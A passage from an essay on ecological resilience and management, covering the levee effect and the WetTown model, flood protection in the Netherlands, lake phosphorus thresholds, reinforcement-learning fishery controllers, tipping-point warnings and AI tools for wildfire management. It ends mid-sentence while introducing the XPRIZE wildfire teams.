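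The ecologist John Ogden compared nesting records from 1931–1946 with those from 1974–1989. Large colonies near the coast had mostly disappeared as less fresh water reached the estuaries. Storks, which used to start nesting in November or December, had shifted to late winter, so many chicks were still in the nest when the summer rains dispersed their food. Overall, nesting fell by about 70 to 90 percent, depending on the estimate. Hunters had nearly wiped out some of these birds for their feathers around 1900, but the birds had recovered by the 1930s, so hunting doesn't explain the later decline.

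Soil depth on the farmland is also a slow variable, because drained peat reacts with the air and wastes away. In 1924, scientists at Belle Glade drove a nine-foot concrete post down to the bedrock, leaving its top level with the soil. By the early 2000s, more than five feet of the post stood above the ground. Lower land is harder to keep dry, so the pumping that made farming possible has to increase as the soil sinks. The region came to depend on flood control, which also caused ecological damage of the sort Holling and Meffe described. Planners in the 1940s expected the system to serve about 2 million people by 2000, but it served about three times as many.

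In 2000, Congress approved a restoration plan that was expected to cost about $8 billion and take more than thirty years. The cost estimate has since roughly tripled. The clearest achievement so far is on the Kissimmee River, which flows into Lake Okeechobee. Engineers had turned it into a straight canal by 1971. By 2021, they had filled in 22 miles of the canal and returned water to more than 40 miles of the old winding channel, and wading birds and ducks came back in large numbers. Further south, bridges now let water pass under a road that used to act as a dam, and since 2020 managers have sent more water into Everglades National Park. The largest planned reservoir, which would store water for the dry season, was still unfinished in 2026.

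The birds have not recovered reliably. Surveyors counted about 139,000 nests in south Florida in 2018, the most in decades, but that followed an exceptionally wet year and then a steady dry season. Counts in most later years have been much lower. The 2018 count is encouraging for restoration because it shows that the birds can still respond quickly when wet and dry periods are well timed, but it was mostly due to the weather.

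### The levee effect

In 1945, the geographer Gilbert White argued that flood protection encourages people to settle where a larger flood can reach them. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, turned this idea into a model of an imaginary settlement, WetTown. High water that gets over the levee destroys a share of the town equal to

$$F=1-\exp\left(-\frac{W+\xi H}{\alpha D}\right)$$

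W is how high the water would rise above the river's banks without a levee, H is the height of the levee, and D is the town's distance from the river. The levee narrows the river, which raises the flood by a share ξ of the levee's height. Di Baldassarre and colleagues set ξ at 0.5. They set α, which depends on the shape of the land, at 0.01. If W + ξH is no higher than H, the levee holds and there is no damage.

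The table applies their formula to a small and a large flood.

| Share of the town destroyed | Water 1.5 m above the banks | Water 3 m above the banks |
|---|---|---|
| No levee, town 1,500 m away | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| Levee of 4 m, town 1,500 m away | None | 28 percent |
| Levee of 4 m, town 1,000 m away | None | 39 percent |

The levee prevents the small flood completely, but it raises the large one from 3 metres to 5, and the damage increases further if the town has moved closer to the river.

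A flood shocks the people of WetTown, who then want to live further from the river. Their awareness of the risk halves in about 15 years, and as it fades, they move back for the benefits of trading by the river. After a flood, they raise the levee if the damage exceeds the cost of the work and they can still afford it. Raising it halves the shock, since people feel that they have dealt with the problem. The levee then prevents the small floods that would have reminded them of the risk.

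Di Baldassarre and colleagues ran the model for 2,000 years at three different levee costs. When levees were too expensive to build, every high water flooded the town but did moderate damage, and the town eventually settled at a fairly stable distance from the river. When levees were cheap, floods were rare but catastrophic, and the town grew the least. The levees in these runs lost about half their height in 200 years. When they lost only about 5 percent, the town with cheap levees still had rare, severe floods, but it grew the most.

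The model therefore doesn't show that levees are a mistake. Much of what it finds, including the higher water levels and the false sense of security, is built into its assumptions. Di Baldassarre and colleagues call it an "educated hypothesis" and do not offer it as a way to predict what a real town will do. Their historical example is Occhiobello, on the Po in Italy, where the population and the levees grew together until a levee failed in 1951. The population fell sharply, people built higher levees, and growth resumed. Using a later version of the model, Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues found in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015) that "green" societies, which adapt to floods by moving instead of building levees, tended to suffer less when floods became more frequent.

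### Measuring the levee effect

Ding, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, used annual maps of land use to compare urban growth before and after the completion of thousands of American levees. Urban areas on the protected flood plains expanded 62 percent faster after construction, compared with 29 percent in the surrounding counties. But the effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, which they attribute to laws that restricted building on flood plains.

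Towns may build levees because they already expect to grow, so some of the growth that follows a levee could have happened anyway. To account for this, *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compares how development changed over time in places with and without new levees. It finds that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 percent, an effect that faded gradually over decades. American households also buy about a fifth less flood insurance after a levee goes up, so they are less able to recover if it fails.

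The newest global figures are harder to interpret. *Mapping global floodplain development disparities highlights drivers underlying intensifying flood losses* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2000 and 2020, economic output per square kilometre grew 4.51 times as fast in areas protected against a 100-year flood as in areas with less than 10-year protection. The paper attributes this to the levee effect, but prosperous and growing places can also afford better levees. *New Insights Into Global Flood Hazard and Risk Considering Levees* (Zhao, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) simulates the world's rivers with and without levees. In the simulations, levees greatly reduced flooding overall but increased it in unprotected stretches. Population growth offset so much of the benefit that the number of people affected is now about as high as it was in earlier decades without levees,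 though without levees the larger population would have suffered more floods.

None of these figures shows that levees increase average damage. Suppose a levee cuts the chance of a flood from one in ten each year to one in a hundred. If each flood destroyed the same share of the property at risk, that property would have to grow tenfold before average annual damage returned to its earlier level. A 62 percent higher growth rate would take a long time to produce that increase. Ding and colleagues acknowledged in *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* that they had measured urban growth and that a better definition of the levee effect would include risk. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that levees exchange many small floods for a few very damaging ones. A rich country might sensibly accept that exchange, but a town that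 can't afford to rebuild might not.

### Where protection has worked

Raw damage figures make flood control look worse than it is. Knox (2022) notes that American flood losses were 2.5 times as high in the second half of the twentieth century as in the first, after the country had spent billions of dollars on protection. But by then there was also far more property for floods to damage.

Paprotny, Tilloy and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution of flood impacts shows strong benefits of adaptation in Europe*, took this growth into account. They modelled 1,729 European floods from 1950 to 2020, then modelled them again with one factor at a time held at its 1950 level. Losses nearly doubled, from €37 billion in the 1950s to €71 billion in the last decade studied, but fell by about two thirds relative to the size of the economy. Deaths fell almost fivefold. Economic growth alone would have nearly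 quadrupled the losses. Lower vulnerability, meaning that a given flood destroyed a smaller share of what it reached, cut them by 63 percent. Better warnings, emergency services and buildings all contributed. Stronger flood defences reduced deaths, losses and the number of people affected by 14 to 21 percent, which understates their value because the study left out floods they prevented entirely.

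The results also bear on the levee effect. If levees had drawn people from the rest of a region onto its flood plains, local changes in land use should have made floods much worse. Paprotny and colleagues found that such changes, together with shifts in the types of industry, added only 1 percent to the number of people affected and 6 percent to economic losses. The levee effect may be weaker in Europe than in the United States, but their data can't rule out dangerous growth behind levees that have not yet failed.

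*The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* (2026) found that levees reduced losses in American metropolitan areas by up to $20,000 per insurance policyholder, more than any other measure did. This finding supports the critics of Holling and Meffe, although a saving per policyholder doesn't account for the number of households that moved in because of the levees.

The Netherlands is the critics' best case. In 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes and killed 1,836 people there. The country then shortened its coastline with dams and storm barriers and raised its dikes, and its main defences against the sea and the large rivers have held since. But in 1995, officials evacuated about 250,000 people because they feared the river dikes would fail. A smaller canal dike at Wilnis failed during a drought in 2003 because its peat had dried out and was too light to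 hold back the water. In 2021, the main defences could not prevent severe flooding along small tributaries in the south.

After the flood scare of 1995, the Dutch changed how they managed their rivers. Their Room for the River programme spent about €2.3 billion at more than thirty places to raise the safe capacity of the Rhine's branches from 15,000 to 16,000 cubic metres a second. At Nijmegen, engineers moved a dike 350 metres inland and dug a second channel. In the Overdiepse Polder, farmers rebuilt their farms on mounds so that the river could occasionally flood their fields. The dikes remain, and engineers still decide where the water goes. Question of Cities' *Giving rivers room to move* criticises this and similar programmes for concentrating on flood protection and missing chances to help wildlife.

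Room for the River follows part of the golden rule, because it restores some of the variation that the dikes had removed. But it is also highly competent control. Since 2017, the Dutch have also based national safety standards partly on what would happen if each dike failed, which the people of WetTown never tried. A growing town can therefore justify a stronger dike before a disaster occurs. This compensates for the levee effect without preventing it. It also commits the country to paying for ever stronger dikes, which the Netherlands can sustain for now because it is rich and attentive to flood risk.

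### Floods and droughts beyond experience

*The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich, Van Loon and colleagues, 2022) compares 26 pairs of floods and 19 pairs of droughts, with each pair in the same area and an average of 16 years apart. Vulnerability was lower during the second event in 80 percent of the pairs, so people in most of these areas had learned something from the first.

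Holling and Meffe's theory implies that shocks of the same size should do more damage over time, but in these data they usually did less. Among the pairs where the second event was about as severe as the first, damage fell in eight and rose in only one, a pair of droughts in California. This is evidence against the theory, but not a very demanding test of it, because the first event was often bad enough to prompt reforms and 16 years is only about the half-life of memory in WetTown. A test of the levee effect would need pairs separated by two or three generations without a major event.

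In two pairs, damage fell even though the second event was more severe:

- On the Danube in Germany and Austria, the peak flow at one gauge was 10,100 cubic metres a second in 2013, compared with 7,700 in 2002. Damage fell from €4 billion to €2.32 billion. The two countries had spent about €3.6 billion on flood management in between, and had improved their warnings and their cooperation across borders.
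- In Barcelona, damage from flash flooding fell from €33.6 million in 1995 to €3.5 million in 2018, after the city had spent about €136 million on structures such as sewers and had installed real-time controls. More rain fell in 2018, but over 21 hours instead of 4, so this comparison is less impressive than it looks.

In seven pairs, however, the second event was much more severe than the first, and Kreibich and colleagues called it "unprecedented". Damage rose in six of these pairs and fell in none. In Malmö, Sweden, a cloudburst overwhelmed the sewers in 2014 and caused €66 million in damage, compared with €6 million in the earlier flood. After a two-year drought, Cape Town added a dam and prepared ways to restrict water use, but the next drought lasted four years and nearly emptied its reservoirs.

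Kreibich and colleagues gave two reasons why managers struggle with floods larger than those they have experienced. First, levees, sewers and reservoirs stop helping once a flood exceeds their design limit. Second, people usually improve their defences after a disaster, with that disaster in mind, because they find events they have lived through easier to imagine than larger ones. Managers who learn well from every flood can therefore still be unprepared for a larger one.

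But a much larger shock would be expected to do more damage. Kreibich and colleagues had no unmanaged places for comparison, so they can't show whether the earlier improvements made the larger events worse, made no difference, or prevented greater losses. In Cape Town, the dam may well have delayed the crisis. The study's finding supports the fear that protection fails suddenly at its limit, but it doesn't support the further claim that protection creates the disaster.

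### Why floods need a different remedy

Dead wood builds up in a forest without fire, and fir builds up in a forest without budworm. In most towns behind levees, the lost resilience is social. Mainly houses build up, while people forget past floods and become less prepared for the next one. The delta and the drained peat are exceptions because the land itself becomes more vulnerable as it sinks, so the remedy there does have to include water and silt.

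This makes the golden rule a poor guide for towns. A forest agency can restore mild fires, but nobody would let small floods into a city to keep residents aware of the risk. Towns can use other measures in place of that experience. Building rules can keep homes off the lowest land, as American laws apparently did after the 1970s, and insurance can help people recover. Levees set further back can give the river more space. The Institute for Resilient Infrastructure Systems (2026) has assessed a project of this kind on the Missouri River in Nebraska, counting savings on levee repairs and benefits to nature as well as the usual reduction in flood damage.

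These remedies have weaknesses too. Rules that depend on a line on a map can create a new version of the levee effect. According to ASFPM's *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, houses in the United States cluster just outside the official flood zone, where building is cheaper and buyers assume they are safe. Information may also be a weak substitute for experience. Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite interviews with 400 people in flood-prone areas, in which 90 percent said they were aware of the risk mainly because of past floods and only 5 percent mentioned official information. But *The Hidden Value of Soft Infrastructure for Urban Flood Adaptation* found that flood warnings and one-to-one advice on protecting a home were the most effective measures that didn't involve building anything large, so advice about a person's own house may work better than general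 information about the river.

This limits how much operating the river better can help. A human or AI manager who controls only the gates and pumps could handle every ordinary flood perfectly while the town council approved another thousand houses behind the levee. Preventing a disaster also requires influencing the council's decisions about building there.

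## The case that a more capable AI manager would escape the problem

Someone who favours AI management can accept nearly everything in the records of fire, budworm and floods, including that fuel built up and agencies got locked in. But those agencies pursued a single target, planned only a few years ahead, ignored slow variables, cut their monitoring or applied the same rule everywhere, and an AI manager need not do any of this. If it maximised the value of a dry pine forest over the next two hundred years, it would take into account that built-up fuel reduces that value, and would burn some of it on purpose. On this view, the failures Holling and Meffe described came from optimising badly, and a manager that optimised better would avoid them.

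### What an AI manager could change

Agencies concentrate on one product partly because people struggle to weigh hundreds of quantities at once. Early computers were also limited in this way, so the budworm optimiser of 1975 considered one tree at a time. A modern system could predict how each decision affects timber, fuel, birds and water together. But it cannot work out from any amount of data how much timber a rare woodpecker is worth. People have to decide that, and if they leave the woodpecker out of the objective, the AI will sacrifice it for any gain in timber.

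Unlike a fire chief, an AI manager has no career to protect and could plan for the whole century. But officials would still choose its discount rate, and with a high rate it would give little weight to consequences decades away.

In *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999) pointed out that managers watch fast variables, while collapses often come from slow ones. AI could help by estimating wildfire fuel from satellite images or soil phosphorus from farm records, but it can't use a slow variable that nobody has identified. Grass, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2017) worked out the best phosphorus policy for a simplified lake, then applied it to a fuller model that included a slow variable. Leaving that variable out of the policy usually caused only a small loss, but sometimes the lake ended up in the wrong state and the loss was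 considerable.

Cheap sensors and automatic counting would make it less tempting to drop a survey that has found nothing wrong for twenty years. An AI that needs fresh data for every decision would also make a cut to monitoring more obvious. But a legislature could stop funding the sensors, and the AI might keep issuing orders based on old maps.

The Forest Service's 10 a.m. policy applied one rule to every fire, which made it easy to teach and enforce. An AI manager could base its response to each fire on the fuel, the weather and nearby houses. People might not allow this, since neighbours may resent unequal treatment and a court may want a reason that a person can understand.

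Better forecasts would also loosen the limit set by Bode's law. But an AI that controls one part of a system can't fix the incentives of the other users. Grass and colleagues also modelled users who share a lake. When the lake started with too much phosphorus, the only outcome in which no user could gain by changing course alone kept the lake in poor condition. An AI that managed one town's discharge would face the same incentive as the town.

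### Why an optimiser might leave a margin

Researchers have calculated the best policy near a threshold most thoroughly for lakes. In *Optimal phosphorus loading for a potentially eutrophic lake*, Ludwig, Carpenter and Brock (2003) asked how much phosphorus people should let into a lake when the activities that produce it are profitable but clean water is also valuable. Their model includes phosphorus in the mud, a slow variable that can keep a lake turbid long after the inputs fall. In an appendix, they plotted phosphorus loads for different amounts of phosphorus in the water and the mud, at three discount rates. A manager following such a policy has to measure the phosphorus in the mud, because the right load depends on it.

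A simpler lake model shows why the discount rate matters. It leaves out the gradual build-up in the mud:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=u-0.6x+\frac{x^2}{1+x^2}$$

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and u is the load that people add each year. The lake loses 0.6x a year as phosphorus flows out or settles. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the mud, an amount that increases sharply as the lake gets murkier. Under a constant load, the lake can stay clear only if x is below 0.408, and x reaches that level at a load of about 0.102. Once the lake has turned murky, it recovers only if the load falls below about 0.090.

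Suppose people gain ln u each year from the load and lose x² from dirty water. Adding one more small dose of phosphorus brings a gain of 1/u now and does harm of 2x a year for as long as it stays in the water. At a discount rate of r, the best steady level is where the gain equals the total discounted harm:

$$\frac{1}{u}=\frac{2x}{r+0.6-\dfrac{2x}{(1+x^2)^2}}$$

The fraction at the bottom right is the extra recycling that the dose causes. Near the threshold, this recycling cancels almost all of the loss of 0.6, so the dose stays in the lake for a very long time. An optimiser that gives weight to the distant future includes all those years of harm in its calculation, and therefore stops well short of the threshold.

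| Discount rate | Best steady level of phosphorus | Compared with the limit of 0.408 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.336 | 18 percent below |
| 3 percent | 0.353 | 13 percent below |
| 8 percent | 0.404 | 1 percent below |
| 9 percent | 0.417 | 2 percent above |

At a discount rate of 9 percent, the best policy holds the lake slightly past the level at which it would stay clear under a constant load, so the manager has to keep adjusting the load to prevent a collapse. The optimisation is perfect in every row of the table, so an AI manager's competence would not guarantee a safety margin. The New Brunswick officials whose answers implied discount rates of at least 10 percent would have had no margin in this model.

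In the lecture slides *Ecological Economics of Water Quality*, Carpenter similarly advises keeping phosphorus inputs to clear lakes low near the threshold. The best input is lower still if the lake would recover slowly or not at all. A high input can be optimal in some situations, although his analysis left out the harm to waters downstream.

All of this assumes that the manager knows where the threshold is. Carpenter and Lathrop (2008) used 30 years of annual phosphorus budgets to look for a threshold in Lake Mendota. They estimated a 96.6 percent probability that thresholds influenced the lake's condition, but the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range of phosphorus loads. Carpenter concludes that random inputs and uncertainty both lower the best load.

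Uncertainty does not always have this effect, however. Suppose each tonne of phosphorus lets farms earn $1 million a year, up to a maximum of 14 tonnes, and losing the clear lake would cost $6 million a year forever. The manager chooses one load and keeps it:

- If the threshold is known to be 10 tonnes, the best load is 10. This earns $10 million a year, compared with $8 million for using all 14 tonnes and losing the lake.
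- If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 9 and 11 tonnes, the best load is 9, so the manager leaves a margin.
- If the threshold could be anywhere between 7 and 13 tonnes, a completely safe load earns only $7 million. The best choice is to use all 14 tonnes and give up the lake.

A little uncertainty therefore makes the optimiser cautious, but a lot can lead it to risk the lake because caution would mean giving up too much. This is one of the better arguments for a capable AI manager. If it could narrow the range from 7–13 tonnes to 9–11, it would protect the lake instead of sacrificing it, even with the same objective.

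Similar reasoning can lead an optimiser to allow disturbance. Suppose a planned burn costs $2 million, and the expected damage from escaped wildfires is $40,000 in the first year after a burn and rises by $40,000 each year. Burning every ten years keeps the average cost lowest, at $420,000 a year. A manager who compared only the current year's costs would wait about 50 years between burns, at an average cost of $1.06 million a year. The long-term optimiser's plan resembles the golden rule, even though nobody told it to value variation. But this depends on its model including the build-up of fuel. If the model assumed that damage stayed the same from year to year, the cheapest plan would be never to burn.

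### Learned controllers in simulated ecosystems

Exact solutions soon become impossible as a model grows more realistic. Deep reinforcement learning can find good policies without an exact solution. A neural network tries actions in a simulated ecosystem, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually changes so that it chooses well-rewarded actions more often.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) first tested deep reinforcement learning on a simple simulated fishery for which mathematicians already knew the best policy. Over 100 runs, the trained network earned about as much as that policy and left slightly more fish in the water. The paper also applied the network to records of Argentine hake, whose stock fell sharply between 1986 and 2014. The network would have set much lower quotas than the real ones for most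 of that period and eventually closed the fishery, though nobody can know whether the hake would have recovered.

Their second simulation had a threshold and no known best policy. The ecosystem's surroundings deteriorated a little every year, and the manager could pay to slow or reverse this. Large efforts cost disproportionately more than small ones. If the measure of deterioration rose from its starting value of 0.19 to about 0.215, the ecosystem collapsed and recovered by itself only if the measure fell to 0.165.

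The baseline was a "steady-state" rule that exactly offset each year's deterioration. This kept the ecosystem close to the threshold, so random shocks eventually pushed most of the runs across it, and the rule was then too weak to bring them back. The network spent much more at first to move the ecosystem further from the threshold. It did worse than the baseline early on but better by about the 200th step. When a run did cross the threshold, the network usually responded strongly enough to bring it back. In 3 runs out of 100, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the network stopped intervening.

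The network accepted early losses to gain a margin that nobody had told it to keep, as the case for AI management predicts. But Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the network only with a rule that kept no margin. A simple rule with a fixed margin might have done nearly as well.

*Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) used stronger baselines, two standard fishing rules tuned to perform as well as possible in each of four simulated fisheries. Under constant escapement, the fleet catches everything above a fixed stock size and nothing when the stock is below it. Under constant mortality, it catches the same fraction of the stock every year. Each run lasted up to 200 years, ending early with a penalty if any species fell to roughly a tenth of its natural level or less.

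| Simulated fishery | Result |
|---|---|
| One species | The network matched constant escapement, and constant mortality did much worse |
| Three species, one of them fished | All the policies did about equally well |
| Three species, two of them fished | The network did best, then constant mortality, then constant escapement |
| The same, with one fished species growing more slowly over time | The network kept its lead over both rules |

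In the three-species fisheries, one species preyed on the other two. Most of the runs that ended early did so because this predator had almost died out. When the predator became scarce, the network reduced fishing on its prey, whereas the standard rules were based only on the fished species. Cox's suppression path begins when managers overlook a part of the system that they don't sell, and the network avoided that mistake here. The penalty gave it a strong incentive to do so, because it applied to the predator as well as to the two fished species.

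Constant mortality could also protect the ecosystem if the fleet caught less than the most profitable fraction, but this would considerably reduce the catch. The network largely avoided this trade-off because it could vary its fishing with the state of all three species. Training took at most about an hour on two ordinary graphics processors, so computing power would not have been an obstacle for a fishing agency.

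These results come from simulations with generous assumptions. The manager counted every fish accurately, and the fleet carried out its orders perfectly. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also found that the advantage over constant escapement held when they changed the numbers in the model, but they trained a new network for each version. They did not test how well a network trained on one fishery manages a different one, which is the situation a real manager would face.

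The one-species network also sometimes fished heavily when the stock was very low. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues suspect that it learned to do this early in training, when the stock was about to collapse anyway and the best option was to catch what was left. The stock rarely fell that low in later runs, so the network had little chance to unlearn the behavior. This flaw hardly affected its score, but it would matter a great deal to a real fishery recovering from an unexpected disaster.

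### Warnings of an approaching threshold

A manager who knew a threshold was near would not need to know exactly where it was. Systems often recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a threshold, which tends to make fluctuations larger and each measurement more similar to the last. Scientists have used these two signs as generic warnings for years, with mixed results.

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, trained a neural network to recognise when a system is approaching a threshold. Few ecosystems have records of past collapses, so they trained it on a large collection of simulated systems. The network was more sensitive than generic early warning signals and gave fewer false alarms, including on real data. It could also predict some features of the new state, such as whether the system would jump to another level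 or start to oscillate.

Other researchers have extended the method:

- Deb, Sidheekh and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, report that their network reliably predicted observed transitions, from rapid climate changes to the collapse of ecological populations. It also distinguished catastrophic shifts from gentler ones.
- Bury, Dylewsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning*, covered systems that change in steps, like an insect population that breeds once a year. They tested the method on ecological simulations and on experimental data.
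- Zhuge, Li and Chen (2025), in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, tried to predict when the transition will happen. Their method also accepts measurements taken at irregular intervals, which are common in field surveys.

Dablander and Bury (2022) warned in *Deep learning for tipping points* that the results can depend on how researchers clean the data before the network analyses them. Real collapses are also rare, so most alarms can be false. Suppose 20 lakes out of 1,000 are close to a threshold, and a warning system detects 90 percent of those but also raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the others. It will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. An agency that reacted to every alarm would waste most of its effort, and one that had seen many false alarms might ignore the real ones. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* therefore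 recommends reporting the probability of a transition instead of a simple alarm. An AI manager could weigh that probability against the cost of acting.

Warnings also have to come early enough. Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six warning signs on a lake model and got the earliest warning from the high-frequency end of the variance spectrum. They also found that a warning's usefulness depends on the system's inertia, meaning how quickly it reacts to a change in management. In his lecture, Carpenter estimates that lakes give one or two years of warning. A sewage plant could respond in that time, but farmland that has accumulated phosphorus for fifty years will keep leaking it whatever the manager does. For systems like this, the AI would have to stay well away from the threshold from the start, as the optimiser with a low discount rate does.

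Better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions either. In *The Forecast Trap* (2022), Carl Boettiger, who also worked on both studies of learned controllers, used examples from fisheries to argue that the most accurate forecasting model can lead to worse management than a less accurate one. A model can predict next year's catch well under the present policy and still mispredict the effects of a different one.

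### Planning fires instead of fighting them

Planned burning is the most direct way an AI manager could restore variation that people have removed. The manager has to choose which of thousands of forest stands to burn and in what order, then wait for weather that is dry enough for the fire to spread but calm enough to contain it. Computers are good at this kind of large scheduling problem with uncertain forecasts.

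Researchers have applied machine learning to parts of fire management for years. *A review of machine learning applications in wildfire science and management* (2020) describes a 2017 study by Lauer and colleagues that used reinforcement learning to decide when and where to reduce fuel and harvest timber in a fire-prone part of Oregon. It also describes a study from the Sydney area that compared burning across the landscape with burning within 500 metres of houses. *Advancing Forest Fire Prevention* (2024) applies deep reinforcement learning to the placement of firebreaks. *Prescribed Fire Modeling using Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Land Management* (2023) uses machine learning to predict how a planned fire will behave. A prediction that takes seconds would let a crew recheck its plan when the wind changes.

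The objective matters as much here as for lakes. Lauer and colleagues designed their program to maximise wealth from timber, so reducing fuel served its objective only where fire threatened valuable trees. The objective in *Fuel treatment planning* (2016) is to break up areas of heavy fuel while keeping animal habitats connected, which is closer to what Holling and Meffe wanted.

Researchers are also applying AI to fire suppression, as in the 2026 paper *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*. Whether AI reduces or increases the suppression bias therefore depends on which kind of tool agencies adopt.

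A shortage of good plans is only one reason agencies burn so little. They also need trained crews, tolerance for smoke, and protection for the person who lights a fire that escapes. An AI manager could find more safe days to burn, but this would make little difference if nobody was available or willing to burn on those days.

### Machines that keep places wild

In *Designing Autonomy*, Cantrell, Martin and Ellis (2017) took the idea of AI management much further, asking whether a deep-learning system could sustain the autonomy of ecological processes at chosen sites without direct human intervention. They observed that keeping a place wild increasingly takes intensive human work, and that several projects already use partly automated machines to re-seed land or remove invasive species. Harvard's Graduate School of Design compared the technology to the automated systems in self-driving cars.

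The proposal reverses the usual purpose of control. A system that exists to let ecological processes run their course has no timber quota to meet, so it has much less reason to suppress fires or insects. No town or mill would depend on a steady output from the site, which would remove one source of lock-in.

Autonomy is hard to define in a way that a machine can act on. Suppose a new plant species arrives at the site. If the machine removes every newcomer, it is holding the site to an old list of species, which is command-and-control management with an unusual target. But one aggressive weed might take over if the machine leaves every newcomer alone. Someone has to decide which changes count as natural and which count as human interference, and a warming climate makes this harder. Cantrell and colleagues presented the idea as a possibility to explore and raised technical and ethical questions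 about it.

### What the case depends on

An AI manager has to measure the right slow variables, such as fuel in a pine forest or phosphorus in a lake's mud. Ecologists can already list them for some ecosystems. For others, an AI might find candidates by searching old records for quantities that changed before a collapse. But no analysis of the German foresters' timber tables would have revealed the trouble in the soil until the yield fell.

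People also have to give the AI an objective that rewards resilience. A low discount rate and a penalty for collapse help a great deal, as the lake and fishery models show, but only with collapses that the designers thought to include. The designers could also switch a policy off partway through a simulation, as Holling and his colleagues proposed for the budworm, and penalize any growing dependence on the policy.

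Finally, the AI needs permission to let small losses happen. The simulated network that protected its ecosystem did worse than the baseline for many years before it did better. A real manager with those early results might lose its funding or be ordered to change course. The Forest Service's instruction to suppress every unplanned fire in 2026 would have prevented even a perfect optimiser from letting a mild one burn. Officials could agree in advance on how much forest, timber or money the AI may sacrifice each year, but they would have to keep to that agreement even if a planned burn destroyed someone's house.

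## The case that a more capable AI manager would make it worse

In 1975, Holling and colleagues computed spraying and cutting rules for New Brunswick. They ended their study by warning that applied systems analysts, using methods like theirs, might be able to promise only "larger disasters, achieved faster". They expected this unless analysts planned for what they did not know, considered the wider society, and learned to communicate with people outside their field.

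They wanted managers to put less effort into making failure unlikely and more into limiting the damage it would do, for two reasons. First, industrial society had always learned to manage resources by trial and error, but its trials had become so large that a single error could do more damage than society could withstand. Second, evidence from fisheries and forests suggested that resilience can shrink unnoticed until an ecosystem collapses.

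An agency would probably buy an AI manager to detect smoke sooner and send aircraft faster, so that fewer fires escape. But if fuel builds up in the meantime, the fires that do escape will be larger, and better control might increase the total damage.

### Fewer escaped fires, but larger ones

A simple illustration with made-up numbers shows when this would happen. Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year until it has 50 units, when rotting catches up with new growth. Each year there is a chance p that a fire escapes and burns all the fuel. The damage is the square of the fuel, so a fire does 100 units of damage if it comes ten years after the last one, and 2,500 if it comes after fifty years or more. If fires can escape at any moment, the average damage per year is

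$$\frac{2}{p}\left[1-(1+50p)\,e^{-50p}\right]$$

If fuel never stopped building up, the average would be 2/p.

| Chance of an escape each year | Average damage per year | Average damage per escaped fire | Average damage per year if fuel never stops building up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 19 | 192 | 20 |
| 2 percent | 26 | 1,321 | 100 |
| 0.1 percent | 2.4 | 2,418 | 2,000 |

An agency that cuts its annual chance of a fire escaping from 10 percent to 2 percent suffers more damage, because the fires it delays have more to burn. If it then cuts the chance to 0.1 percent, damage falls sharply, because fuel eventually stops building up and delaying fires beyond that point doesn't make them more destructive. Damage peaks at a chance of about 3.6 percent, or one escape every 28 years. An agency that starts at 10 percent has to get down to about 1.1 percent before it suffers less damage than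 it did at the start.

The largest possible loss stays at 2,500 however good the agency becomes, but a larger share of escaped fires reach it. That share rises from less than one in a hundred when 10 percent of fires escape to about 95 in a hundred when 0.1 percent do.

Whether better control is eventually worthwhile therefore depends on whether the build-up stops. It stops in Ludwig and colleagues' budworm model because a fully grown forest adds no more branches, but the number of houses behind a levee has no such natural limit.

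The figure of 2,000 in the last column is an average over many thousands of years, so it is less alarming than it looks. If the forest starts with no fuel and fuel keeps building up, average annual damage over the first century is about 16 at a 10 percent chance of escape, 27 at 2 percent and 3 at 0.1 percent. Nearly perfect control would therefore be best for anyone alive today. The result also depends on damage growing faster than fuel. If damage were proportional to fuel, better control would never increase the average.

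Some real forests may already be past the worst point. At the recent rate, an average spot in the Jemez has about a 0.85 percent chance of burning severely each year. In the illustration, lowering a chance that small also lowers average damage, unless fuel keeps building up for more than two centuries. The real Jemez is more complicated, because mild fires also burn there and a severe fire can turn forest into shrubland. But the comparison counts against the idea that better suppression must make matters worse wherever fuel builds up.

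Sceptics of AI management can reasonably answer that an agency may never get close to 0.1 percent. Faster detection helps most on calm days, when crews could have stopped many of the fires anyway. Small drones struggle in the strong winds that drive the worst fires. So an agency that starts with many escaped fires could improve as far as the bad middle range and stay there.

The illustration also assumes that the agency only puts fires out. If the AI that achieved 0.1 percent also deliberately burned the forest every ten years, escaped fires would do only about 0.03 units of damage a year, though the burning would have its own drawbacks. Skill at suppression is therefore dangerous mainly when nobody removes the fuel by other means.

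### What agencies and companies are using AI for

Most AI in fire management helps people find fires sooner. California's fire agency has used AI since 2023 to look for smoke in images from more than 1,000 cameras. The Earth Fire Alliance, a non-profit that works with Google, launched its first FireSat satellite in March 2025. It plans a fleet of more than 50, which would spot fires about five metres across and check each place roughly every 20 minutes.

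Autonomous suppression is much less advanced. XPRIZE, a non-profit that runs prize competitions, held the finals of its $11 million wildfire contest in 2026. Each system in the autonomous track had to find and put out a dangerous fire somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres of Alaska within ten minutes of ignition, and leave nearby decoy fires alone (XPRIZE, 2026).

The three teams that took part used quite different equipment:

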